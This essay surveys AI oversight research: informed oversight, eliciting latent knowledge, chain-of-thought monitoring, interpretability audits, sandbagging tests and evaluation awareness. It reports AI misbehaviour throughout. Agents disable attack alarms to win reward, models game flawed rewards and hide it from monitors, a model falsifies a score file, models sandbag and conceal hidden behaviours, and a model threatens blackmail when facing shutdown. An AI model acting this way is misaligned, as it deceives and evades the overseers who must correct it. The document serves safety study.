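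The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that a fixed set of axioms cannot prove K(x) > n for any string x once n is large enough. If it could, a program could search through all proofs until it found one showing that K(x) > n for some x, and then output x. The program would consist of a fixed part of length c and the number n, which takes about log n characters to write. So K(x) would be at most about c + log n, which is far below n when n is large and so contradicts K(x) > n.

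Hasan extends this to the statement "x complies with the policy and K(x) > n", which no fixed set of sound axioms can prove for large n. The extension is correct, but Hasan then concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a certain complexity. This does not follow, because a verifier has to prove only that x complies, not that x is complex. For example, if the policy is "the command does not begin with 'delete'", a program can check a command that ends in a million random characters by reading the first word.

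Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims that verifying safety is coNP-complete, which would make it about as hard in the worst case as the network problems that general-purpose verifiers face. The paper assumes that systems are very flexible and that society will tolerate less error as AI becomes more capable, and it requires safety on every input. It also claims that safe systems make up a vanishingly small share of possible systems. Even if that is true, engineers don't choose systems at random. For example, a program that refuses every request is easy to find, and it is safe if refusing does no harm.

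### Refusing some safe programs

The usual reply to all these results is that a sound verifier does not have to be complete, so it may refuse some safe programs. The Linux kernel already uses such a verifier for eBPF programs, small extensions that users load into it, and rejects any that the verifier cannot prove safe.

Pérez-Acle makes this reply precise. Let P be the set of all safe programs, O the programs that the gatekeeper must admit, and A the ones that it does admit. It needs

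O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

so it has to admit everything required and nothing unsafe. The theorems rule this out if O contains every safe program. They do not rule it out if O is a limited set of jobs, such as scripts that restart machines on a list, written in a form that the gatekeeper can recognise.

Such a verifier also rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured how many on tiny models of programs, using the crudest possible rule, which admits a model only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it. The rule admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states and 47.3% of those with five. Similar rules for keeping a secret admitted 35.3% and 10.9%. A real verifier can do better by working out which parts of a program can actually run, but judging by these results, simple rules become more restrictive as programs grow.

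Programmers can reduce the loss by writing programs that are easy to verify. For example, they can put a limit on every loop and avoid code whose behaviour depends on an unsolved problem, such as a script that wipes a database if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Companies don't need scripts like that. If the verifier rejects a useful script, the AI can write a simpler one that does the same job. seL4's developers also designed their kernel to make the proof easier.

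This is a good answer for the software around an AI, which only needs to do a limited set of jobs. It is less clear whether anyone can design a general AI the same way, but Rice's theorem is not the main obstacle. A typical language model calculates each piece of a word in a fixed number of steps, so in principle a computer could check every input up to a given length. In practice there are far too many inputs, and nobody has a formula for most of the properties that matter.

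## Informed oversight: what an overseer has to know

A gate can enforce a rule about one folder, but many of the server AI's decisions have no such rule. Opening a port in the firewall might let a supplier deliver data or let an intruder in, so somebody has to judge each case. In Christiano's version of informed oversight, the overseer's score for each action is also the reward that trains the AI.

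Christiano warned in 2016 that even an overseer smarter than the agent can give a harmful action a high score. The agent may have chosen the action using a fact that the overseer has no practical way of finding.

### The copied painting and the silent alarm

His first example was an agent that has to produce original art. If it copies a painting, an expert who has never seen that painting may think the result is new, because nothing on the canvas shows how the agent made it. The Alignment Newsletter, in which the researcher Rohin Shah summarises work on AI safety, describes a similar case in which the agent writes a novel that plagiarises a single book. If the agent could have used any of ten million books, an overseer who spent a minute on each would need 19 years to check them all. The agent already has the information needed to identify the book, and if it named the book, even a much less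 able overseer could confirm the plagiarism in an afternoon.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who questioned Christiano about the problem, didn't see why original art mattered and asked for an example with higher stakes. Christiano pointed him to an agent that defends a computer system. The overseer wants to reward the agent for preventing attacks, but can only reward it when there is no sign of one. The agent can earn that reward either by keeping attackers out or by disabling whatever would reveal them.

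Watching everything the agent does may not help, because an overseer could see every bit that crosses a network connection and still have almost no idea what those bits will do when they arrive. The agent can also cause harm without malice, since training favours whatever scores well, and a network with a broken alarm scores as well as a safe one.

The agent could know more than a cleverer overseer because it learns by having its weights adjusted over a vast number of examples. Some of what it learns may be patterns that nobody has written down, such as a faint change in traffic that tends to come before a break-in. Dai suggested giving the overseer the same training data. Christiano thought this was a reason to hope the problem could be solved, but saw no guarantee that the overseer would learn as much from the data as the agent had.

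### Knowing whatever the agent knows

Christiano concludes that the overseer must know everything the agent knows about how good an action is. The Alignment Newsletter gives a rough argument for why this would be enough. Let U(a) be the true value of an action a, and let the overseer's score be its best estimate of that value:

r(a) = E_overseer[U(a)].

If the agent chooses a₁ over a₂ because a₁ has the higher score, then the overseer believes that a₁ is better. Anyone who trusts the overseer's beliefs more than the agent's or their own should believe it too, and so should expect the agent to choose well. The argument assumes that the agent picks the action with the higher score, even in situations unlike those in training.

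In 2019, Christiano tried to define this kind of trust. Suppose an engineer is deciding whether to rely on the overseer, and E is the engineer's own expectation. The engineer trusts the overseer over the agent if, for any quantity X and any information I about what the two of them believe,

E[X | I] = E[E_overseer[X] | I].

For example, let X be 1 if there is an intruder in the network and 0 otherwise. Suppose the engineer learns that the overseer puts the probability of an intruder at 10% and the agent puts it at 90%. If the equation holds, the engineer's estimate will be 10%, because the overseer has already accounted for any good reasons behind the agent's 90%. Christiano calls an overseer "universal" if it meets this standard for every agent up to some level of complexity.

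The definition needs a way to find out what the agent believes, and asking the agent won't work if it is hiding something. Christiano therefore counts any belief that a reasonable reading of the agent's code, memory or behaviour would attribute to it. He has no precise definition of "reasonable", but it excludes saying that a program knows Fermat's Last Theorem is true just because it answers "yes" to every question.

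The standard is high, but the overseer doesn't have to understand every step of the agent's calculation. Christiano's example is linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. It finds the line far more easily than a person could by hand, but it probably doesn't involve any knowledge that the person lacks.

The definition also has a gap. It concerns whom the engineer would trust, and people sometimes trust arguments that are convincing but wrong, so an overseer that produced them could satisfy the equation.

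### Why not refuse anything unclear?

Dai asked why the overseer couldn't give a low score to any action it doesn't understand. Christiano's main answer is that the system would then fall behind its competitors. Suppose an unusual firewall setting works very well, for reasons that are extremely hard to discover. A strict overseer would give it a low score. The overseer might work out the reasons years later with help from more capable AI, but by then the agent would have found better settings with even more obscure reasons. This is the particle accelerator dilemma from Christiano's 80,000 Hours interview, and it recurs each time the agent improves.

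It's also unclear what refusing would mean in practice. Almost any action has some consequences the overseer understands and others it doesn't, so a rule of rejecting whatever it doesn't understand could rule out almost every action.

Dai then asked why the overseer couldn't approve the setting because it visibly works. This raises the broken alarm problem again, since the agent may know that the results only look good. Dai replied that people run the same risk without any AI. An engineer with an unreliable attack detector might try a series of changes, notice that the warnings stop after one of them, and apply it to every machine, without realising that the change has stopped the detector from detecting attacks. Christiano accepts that powerful trial and error is dangerous whoever does it, but thinks that "things like this have worked before" is too useful a way of reasoning to give up.

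From this he argues that any efficient aligned system may have to solve informed oversight. Training gives a model knowledge of which actions turn out well. If its overseer lacks that knowledge, the overseer can't reward the model for using it to help people. The developer then has to either leave the knowledge unused and lose to a less careful rival, or reward apparent success and risk being deceived.

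Some of this argument assumes that the agent is trained on scores. Dai asked whether the problem would disappear if the agent learned to imitate its overseer instead. Christiano expected imitation to be uncompetitive unless training on scores turned out to add nothing. He added that an imitator could develop its own goals, and that an overseer would need to know what the imitator knew to notice them. The argument is weaker where people can accept some loss of performance. For example, a company whose AI mainly restarts machines and clears disks would lose little by rejecting every action that its engineers can't understand.

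Giving people an off switch doesn't avoid the problem either, because they have to know when to use it. Earlier theory about whether an AI would let people switch it off assumed that those people know everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, points out that an AI might have vast amounts of private information in many of the settings where shutdown matters most.

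### Asking the agent to explain itself

The simplest way to inform the overseer is to have the agent supply evidence with its action, such as a list of the paintings it studied. William Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* considers an agent that tries to maximise the overseer's score plus a bonus for an informative explanation. This approach fails when a good explanation would lower the score.

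Suppose the overseer gives a copied painting 9 points if it seems original and 1 point if the agent admits to copying. An original painting gets 5 points, and a full explanation earns a bonus of 3.

| What the agent does | Score | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies and says nothing | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Copies and admits it | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Paints an original and explains it | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The agent scores highest by copying and not disclosing it. A bonus of 6 for an informative explanation would make the original painting the best choice, with 11 points, but large bonuses also favour actions that are easy to explain over better actions that are hard to explain. The overseer also has to measure how informative an explanation is without knowing what the agent left out.

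Christiano has two further objections to relying on explanations. Sometimes the overseer needs to know why an action is bad, and the agent has no incentive to reveal this. Debate tries to fix this by having a second AI argue the other side. Explanations also can't convey knowledge that consists of complicated patterns across all of the training data.

If the overseer can't count on a confession, it could impose larger penalties where detection is less likely, as Saunders proposes in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. For the novel, the overseer could open one random book out of the ten million. It would have a one in ten million chance of finding the copied one, so it would multiply the penalty by ten million. On average, the agent's penalty for plagiarism would then be the same as if the overseer always caught it.

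As Saunders acknowledges, this works only if the overseer can describe a set of clues that always includes one that would expose the agent. An overseer looking for plagiarism can use a catalogue of books, but nobody has a catalogue of all the ways to hide an attack on a network. The agent also has to understand the penalty without having experienced it. An agent that learns by trial and error could write a million plagiarised novels and still have only a 10% chance of ever being caught, so it would probably learn that copying is fine.

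### Looking inside the agent

An overseer that can examine an agent's internals depends less on the agent's honesty. Christiano thought this was feasible in some cases. If the agent looks up pictures in an external memory while it paints, the overseer can check which ones it looked at. But if the agent has memorised a painting in its weights, it doesn't need to look anything up, so the overseer has no record to check. According to Arbital's summary of the problem, the overseer must also know something about how the agent's mind is organised, and a solution with weaker assumptions would be better.

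The results, like the explanations the Alignment Research Center is looking for, wouldn't have to be readable by people. An AI overseer could use them directly, which made Shah more optimistic about the approach.

However, the finished agent may not contain all the evidence. Suppose a model searches during training for ways to betray its developers, and further training compresses the results into something like a lookup table of what to do in each situation. Nobody would say that such a table has beliefs or plans. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, used this case to argue that the overseer has to understand the entire training process.

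He suggested saving successive versions of the model and having an overseer built from earlier versions inspect them. If the overseer found the beginnings of an attack, developers would retrain from a version saved before it started. If the overseer's inspections work up to some point in training and fail after it, it can avoid inspecting every version by checking the middle one, discarding half the sequence and repeating. For 100,000 saved versions, that takes about 17 checks.

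The proposal relies on the model changing gradually during training, so that earlier versions can help an overseer understand each new one. Dai doubted that training would stay gradual, because a future algorithm might predict where a series of small changes was heading and jump straight there. Hubinger said he would be fairly surprised if that happened, but agreed that nobody had yet worked out what an overseer should look for in these inspections.

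Dai also suggested that training might try many lines of thought and keep one that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer. The agent might not be thinking about deception at all, so even an overseer who could read all its thoughts would find no plan to deceive. Hubinger expected the more serious attacks to come from the model, since the training process is slower and less intelligent. But a slow process can still find a flaw if it runs long enough.

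### Giving the overseer AI help

The remaining option is to make the overseer more capable. In amplification, a person judges an action by asking many copies of the agent sub-questions. A hundred copies working for an hour can do far more thinking than one copy choosing an action in a second.

More thinking doesn't necessarily reveal what the agent has learned. The copies have the same weights, but they can contribute only what they can put into words or reach by explicit reasoning. If the agent rejects a firewall setting because of a pattern that none of its copies can describe, the team may never find out why. Christiano thinks it is far from obvious that any procedure would recover everything the agent has learned.

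Some people compare the agent to a lobbyist, who can give a politician a normal reason to support a bill that secretly serves someone else. This comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because a lobbyist has studied the bill for longer than the politician and knows details the politician never sees, whereas the overseer is supposed to see whatever the agent sees and have more computing power. These advantages are a reason to hope that the overseer can keep up with the agent, but they don't prove that it will.

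### Checking a hundred decisions in a million

An overseer with a large team of assistants also takes much longer to judge an action than the agent takes to choose it. If the server AI makes a million decisions at one second each, it finishes in about twelve days. A person who spent a day reviewing each decision would need more than 2,700 years.

The company could pick 100 decisions at random and have someone spend a day reviewing each. If the agent can't predict which decisions the company will pick, it has an incentive to treat every decision as if someone might study it for a day. Christiano's rule of thumb is that if a review costs ten times as much as a decision, the overseer should review fewer than one decision in ten, so that oversight costs less than running the agent.

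The agent still has to learn how to behave from only 100 scores. Christiano hopes that it can combine these with the many unscored decisions and with easier-to-obtain hints about what the overseer wants. Shah worries that 100 scores may not provide enough information to identify what the overseer wants.

Even if the agent learns well from each score, the sample may miss its worst decisions. If a share p of all decisions is bad, a random sample of 100 includes at least one bad decision with probability

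1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰.

| Bad decisions in a million | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 99.4% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.01% |

If the reviewers find nothing wrong in the sample, they can therefore be 95% confident only that fewer than about 30,000 of the million decisions were bad.

For many jobs this is good enough. If the AI restarts the wrong machine, a few users wait a minute while an engineer restarts the right one. If this happens often, reviewers will soon notice, and training can correct it before it does much harm. This works only if people can recover from the errors and the unchecked decisions resemble the checked ones.

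A single decision to send the customer database to a stranger violates the recovery condition. The sample has a one in 10,000 chance of including that decision, and even if it does, the data has already been sent by the time anyone reviews it. The resemblance condition fails if the agent can tell when it is under review, or if circumstances change after the sample is taken, for instance when an intruder appears.

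Reviewers can do better if they know in advance which decisions matter most. Christiano suggests including more high-stakes decisions in training and reducing the weight of each to compensate. The company could also review every firewall change before it takes effect and sample only the restarts. But this doesn't help with a high-stakes command that looks routine. Christiano wrote that nobody really knew what to do about decisions that are both very rare and very important, though simulations might help to avoid obvious mistakes.

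In a December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, he still favoured reviewing a random sample of decisions, with supervisor AIs helping to judge them. Their help improves each review but doesn't make a rare disaster more likely to turn up in the sample. AIs that needed little enough compute to review every decision could improve the chance of finding one, if they knew what the agent knew.

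### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021, Christiano and his colleagues at the Alignment Research Center returned to the problem under the name "eliciting latent knowledge". Latent knowledge is information that a model has computed but that its output doesn't reveal. Their main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras. A neural network predicts what the cameras will show after each action the AI might take. Developers add a second component, called a reporter, that reads the network's internal activity and answers questions such as "is the diamond still there?"

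The developers train the reporter on cases in which they know the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. An honest one translates the network's information about the situation into ordinary language. The other predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe and reports that. Their answers are the same as long as people judge the situation correctly.

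Then a thief steals the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The network may well represent the theft, because predicting the camera's picture requires information about the photograph. The honest reporter answers that the diamond is gone, while the other answers that it is still there, because a person would think so.

Collecting more examples doesn't separate the two reporters. If the developers understand a case, both reporters answer it correctly. If a trick fools the developers, they record the wrong answer, and training penalises the honest reporter for disagreeing with them.

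The developers could give AI assistants to the people who label the cases, to help them see through more tricks. But a reporter that predicts people's beliefs would then predict the beliefs of people with assistants, and it would still fail on any trick that fooled those people.

They could also favour the simpler reporter, hoping that translating what the network knows is simpler than simulating a person. That may be true if the network represents the vault in terms of diamonds and thieves. If it tracks every atom instead, the honest reporter has to work out which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond, which could be more complicated than predicting what a person would say.

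Developers can test a reporter on questions where one group of people knows more than another. For instance, they could train it on a child's answers and then ask it questions that the child gets wrong and an adult gets right. If it gives the adult's answers, it has learned more than the child's beliefs. People can't run this test on questions that no adult can answer.

These examples show that people's answers alone can't determine which reporter training produces, but not that training would usually produce the dishonest one. The Alignment Research Center was looking for a method that works even in the worst case, so a single plausible counterexample was enough to reject a proposal. The centre later suggested flagging outputs that look good for unusual reasons, to try to catch cases like the photograph without translating everything the network knows.

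### When the scoring stops

Christiano came to think that informed oversight was no longer the most serious problem. He treats what an agent might do after training, when nobody is scoring it, as a separate question.

The Alignment Newsletter illustrates this with RSA-2048, the product of two very large primes that nobody has worked out. Suppose an agent has learned to behave well until it sees these primes. They never appear in training, so the agent gets perfect scores. Even an overseer who knows everything the agent knows could miss the danger, because the agent may not know how it will behave when it sees them.

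Developers would have to search for situations in which the agent would do something unacceptable. If the agent would misbehave only after seeing the factors of RSA-2048, the searcher couldn't produce them, so it would have to feed a description of the situation ("you have just seen the factors") into the agent's internals. The searcher also needs to recognise harm, which is why Christiano considers informed oversight necessary for this search as well as for training. Shah hopes that situations in which an agent deliberately works against people have enough in common for a searcher to find them all. Experiments could support that hope, but they couldn't rule out a trigger nobody had thought to look for.

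## How well overseers can judge current models

Christiano's standard requires an overseer to know everything the agent knows about an action. Nobody can measure this directly, but researchers can plant misbehaviour in a model and count how often an overseer finds it. Besides the action itself, an overseer of a current language model can examine the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before it answers, and the activity inside the network while it runs.

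### Reading the chain of thought

Before the server AI opens a port in the firewall, for example, it may write several pages about which logs it read and what it expects the change to do. A monitor, usually another language model, reads these pages and flags anything suspicious. The company can then block the command, replace it with a safer one or pass the case to an engineer.

A model's written reasoning can reveal things that its actions don't. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model writing "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". An overseer who saw only the transfer might take it for an ordinary payment. The paper is a position statement by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations. It gives reasons to expect useful information in the written reasoning, but reports no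 experiment of its own.

One reason is the way transformers work. A transformer writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, information moves up through a fixed stack of layers and cannot move back down. If a calculation needs more steps in a row than the stack provides, the model must write down an intermediate result and read it back when producing later tokens. For hard enough tasks, the chain of thought is therefore the model's working memory. The other reason is that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

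The working-memory argument is the stronger of the two, but it only shows that some of the reasoning for a hard task has to appear in the text, and the incriminating part may not. Some harmful acts also take hardly any reasoning, such as the server AI emailing the customer database to a stranger with one command. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe risks probably need extended reasoning, especially those that require planning ahead, but they call this an open question.

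Training can also make a model's chain of thought less informative. Developers usually reward a reasoning model only for its final answer, so it isn't penalised for writing "Let's hack" in its chain of thought. If they also reward the chain for being short, polite or free of bad intentions, the model learns to write chains that score well, whether or not they reflect how it reached the answer. Developers may also change the chain unintentionally when they train answers to please people, because the same weights produce both. If they greatly increase training on results alone, the chain might gradually stop being readable English.

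### When the reward contradicts the instructions

A flawed reward can cause the problem even if nobody scores the chain of thought. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on rewards that contradicted their instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the reward went only to answers that exceeded it. In another, the model had to score two answers that people liked equally, and earned more by favouring the one from Google's Gemini. In the third, it wrote programs and earned the reward if they passed some but not all of the tests.

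By the end of training, the models did what the flawed reward favoured in 87% of runs on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct reward. The monitor, which saw the instructions and the chain of thought but not the answer, flagged only 18% of the runs in which a model cheated. In the word-limit task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote answers up to three times that length.

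One of the study's scores multiplies two rates:

(share of runs flagged when the reward was flawed) × (share of runs not flagged when the reward was correct).

A perfect monitor scores 1, and a monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average here was 0.17, worse than a coin flip, because the monitor hardly flagged anything.

These numbers measure how little the chain revealed. They don't measure how well a company's whole system of oversight would do, since anyone who saw the answers could have counted the words. The cheating was also easy, and a model doesn't need working memory to write too much, so the results don't test the argument about hard tasks. They do show that a model's habit of writing out its reasoning is, by itself, a poor reason to rely on the chain.

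Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy that didn't require developers to know about the flaw in advance. They gave a language model a selection of runs with high and low rewards, asked it to describe what the reward seemed to favour, and added this description to the prompts during training. The chains then often stated the bias, and the monitoring scores rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

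Another approach is to train directly for readable reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) added a training stage that increases the mutual information between the chain and the output, which measures how much the chain helps to predict the output. This restored most or all of the lost monitorability in three test models with degraded chains. A model could score well on this measure by stating the answer in its chain without explaining it. However, the researchers report that reasoning which affects the result also became more common, which is some evidence against that worry.

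### Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor

Earlier in 2026, there was some reason to hope that monitoring would keep working. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes tests of whether 13 models could follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as writing it only in lower-case letters. Compliance rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Larger models did somewhat better, but compliance fell when models reasoned for longer. A model that can't control the style of its reasoning probably can't disguise it from a monitor either.

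However, the two abilities are only loosely linked. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared them in 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the kinds of instruction and monitoring test.

In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety and security rules less often than Sol. OpenAI still monitors all use of Astra with tools, but it concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

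One possible explanation is that a more capable model needs to write less down. Another is Astra's architecture. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which send information through the same layers several times before writing a token. This lets the model do more steps of calculation without writing any text, which weakens the working-memory argument.

In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) describe Astra's use of loops as speculation. They tested whether loops make small open models harder to monitor. They gave a model a question with a hint, told it not to reveal the hint's role, and checked whether a monitor could still detect that role in the reasoning. When they raised the number of loops from four to eight in a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the monitoring score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on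 logic questions and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions. The score stayed roughly the same on five of the eight tasks. Overall, looped models were no harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

So loops may explain part of Astra's decline, but nobody has shown that they do. Some safety researchers Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might go further until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

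*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says that developers need to find out which dangerous things a model can do without a chain of thought before they base a safety argument on reading its reasoning. This has become more urgent because, according to a finding cited by Wang and colleagues, Astra can solve complex reasoning tasks with no chain of thought.

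### Reading the activity inside the network

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. Researchers use interpretability tools to look for meaningful patterns in these lists. The simplest tool, a linear probe, is a weighted sum of the numbers. Researchers choose the weights using labelled examples, so that a high total indicates, for instance, that the model is being deceptive. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks each list into a small number of active patterns, which researchers try to label. Researchers can use these tools without working out the network's whole algorithm, which they would have to do for a compact proof.

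A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, translates the activity into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic researchers in July 2026, explains how it works. Let h be the list of numbers at some middle layer. The researchers calculate how a small change in h would alter the final layer's list, both at the current token and at later ones, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

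J = average of ∂h_final/∂h.

Multiplying h by J gives a rough prediction of the final layer. The model's own last step then turns this into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones h makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

For example, the researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the lens, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. This shows the model used the pattern to work out the answer.

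An overseer could use the lens to notice what a model leaves out of its text. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an audit in which Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. As the model typed the false figures, "manipulation" appeared in the lens. In another model that researchers had trained to write sabotaged code, the lens showed "secretly" and "fraud" even on ordinary coding requests.

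The patterns the lens finds make up less than a tenth of the network's activity. When the researchers deleted them, Claude still wrote fluently and could pick facts out of a passage, but its performance on multi-step problems fell to almost nothing. This is encouraging because complicated attacks probably need several steps of reasoning.

The lens is less encouraging for informed oversight in general. One of Christiano's worries was an agent that rejects a firewall setting because of a pattern none of its copies can describe. The lens is designed to find things the model could put into words, so it would probably miss that pattern. It also works only for single-token concepts unless researchers extend it, and its results are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers.

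### A blind test of the auditors

Researchers succeed more easily when they already know what they are looking for, so Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a blind test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means that a model hides how capable it is. If the server AI sandbagged a test of hacking skills, the company might give it permissions that it would otherwise refuse.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models for a blue team of similar size to audit. Two of the models sandbagged, meaning they did worse on some tests than they could have. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to confuse the blue team. The blue team had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the red team had trained any of the models.

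In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. It classified one model out of five correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and labelling all three harmless models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It classified two correctly. Random guessing would get two or three right on average.

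The probes did better than reading transcripts. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but the double negatives also triggered them, and the team found it hard to know when to trust the results. The most useful method was to train a model on a single correct answer to a test question, which restored the full performance of every sandbagger but sometimes improved the harmless models too. A company could therefore use this method to remove sandbagging without knowing which models were doing it.

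The study had only one blue team and a few models, so it can't give a reliable success rate. The red team had also trained the sandbagging in directly, so the models didn't have to reason about it and their chains of thought couldn't reveal it. A model that sandbagged as a result of its own reasoning might be easier to catch, or harder if it adapted to the auditors.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied a larger sample in *AuditBench* by replacing the human auditors with an AI. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and trained them not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted an audit as a success if any guess was right.

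The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits using only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the network. It used a helper model to write many varied text openings, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format.

Tools that read or changed internal activity helped with some models. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% for one group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations. Some tools produced good evidence, but the auditor ignored it, confused it with noise or failed to turn it into a correct guess. A stronger auditor than Haiku might use the tools better.

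### Rating overseers and AIs on one scale

These audits don't show how quickly oversight gets worse as the AI pulls ahead of its overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If the overseer has rating G and the AI has rating H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

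Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer rated 400 points below the AI wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers had language models play four games against one another and gave each model separate ratings as overseer and as opponent. They compared these with a rating of general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. A model's skill at a particular game might not improve until its general ability reaches some minimum, might then rise steadily, and might eventually level off. The slope of the rising part measures how much a model's performance as overseer or opponent improves as its general ability increases.

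They also considered a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Suppose a game favours the overseer by 400 points when both sides have equal general ability, and each side gains one game point for every general point. If the AI is 400 general points ahead, a single check succeeds 50% of the time. Two checks across gaps of 200 succeed 76% of the time each, so both succeed 58% of the time. With more than two checks, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. If the game favours the AI at equal general ability, a single check is best.

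The table gives the estimated success rates when the AI is 400 general points ahead and the overseers use the best number of checks.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers have to identify the killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge has to choose the correct side of an argument | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer has to notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
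| Wargames | A monitor has to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The result for debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge could score 50% by guessing. More encouragingly, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters did not become better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, general ability helped the opponents more than the reviewers.

All four rates come from lines fitted to the results, and the researchers assumed that the lines continue without levelling off. This assumption matters a great deal for Backdoor Code, because in the games the models played, even the strongest opponents won no more than about half the time against the weakest reviewers. The 10.0% therefore seems to depend on extending the lines to stronger models.

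The games are also much simpler than real oversight. The researchers told the models to deceive, whereas a real AI might have its own reasons to deceive and a long time to prepare. The hidden faults were often obvious to people. In the wargame, another language model decided whether the AI had escaped, and writing a good escape story is very different from getting out of a secure network. The rates are useful for comparing games, but 9.4% is not an estimate of the chance of controlling a real AI.

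Real data on such methods may not exist yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. AI companies do monitor their models' actions and reasoning, as OpenAI does with Astra, but that is simpler than a chain of ever stronger overseers.

Limited capability may not be the only problem. *The Oversight Gap* (2026), a newer study, tested nine language models as monitors on a task that a 20-line program could do perfectly. In the clearest version, the suspicious cases contained data of the wrong type, and the monitors averaged 60.9%. The study found no sign that more capable models did better, but with nine models it could have detected only a large effect.

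The models recognised the mismatches almost every time once the researchers told them what to compare. Even when the models had the procedure, a gap of 16.2 percentage points remained, which the researchers don't explain. The models failed mostly because they didn't know what to look for. A company could fix that for known problems by giving the monitor better instructions, but it can't write such instructions for an attack nobody has thought of.

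### Models that recognise a test

These tests are all meant to predict how a model will behave in real use. That becomes harder if the model can tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Random reviews of the server AI's decisions have the same weakness, because they work only if the AI can't tell which decisions someone will check.

In a scenario staged by Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 never used the affair for blackmail, although some earlier Claude models had. But the Jacobian lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers switched off these and related patterns, Sonnet 4.5 threatened blackmail some of the time.

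The model's good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on recognising the test. The experiment shows that a perfect score in a staged scenario is weaker evidence than it looks. It doesn't prove that the model would blackmail someone in real use, because switching off patterns changes the network in ways that ordinary work would not.

Many smaller models can recognise tests too, but not very well. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 37 open models both test conversations and real ones. They measured how often each model gave a random test a higher "this is a test" score than a random real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5. The best model reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people, and 24 of the 37 did better than chance. Training a model to follow instructions improved its detection more than making it larger did.

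The models also changed their behaviour, though not always in the direction people fear. On average, 35 models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests. This fell to 12.2% when the prompt said the situation was real and to 13.2% when it said a grader would assess the answer. Some models complied more often when the prompt called the situation hypothetical, one of them by about 30 percentage points. A test could make these models' behaviour look better or worse than it would be in use.

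Part of the models' apparent awareness of being tested was a response to formatting. When the researchers formatted real requests as tests and wrote test questions in casual language, the best score fell to 0.622, and some models that had done well dropped to about chance. Evaluators could make tests harder to recognise by writing them like ordinary messages.

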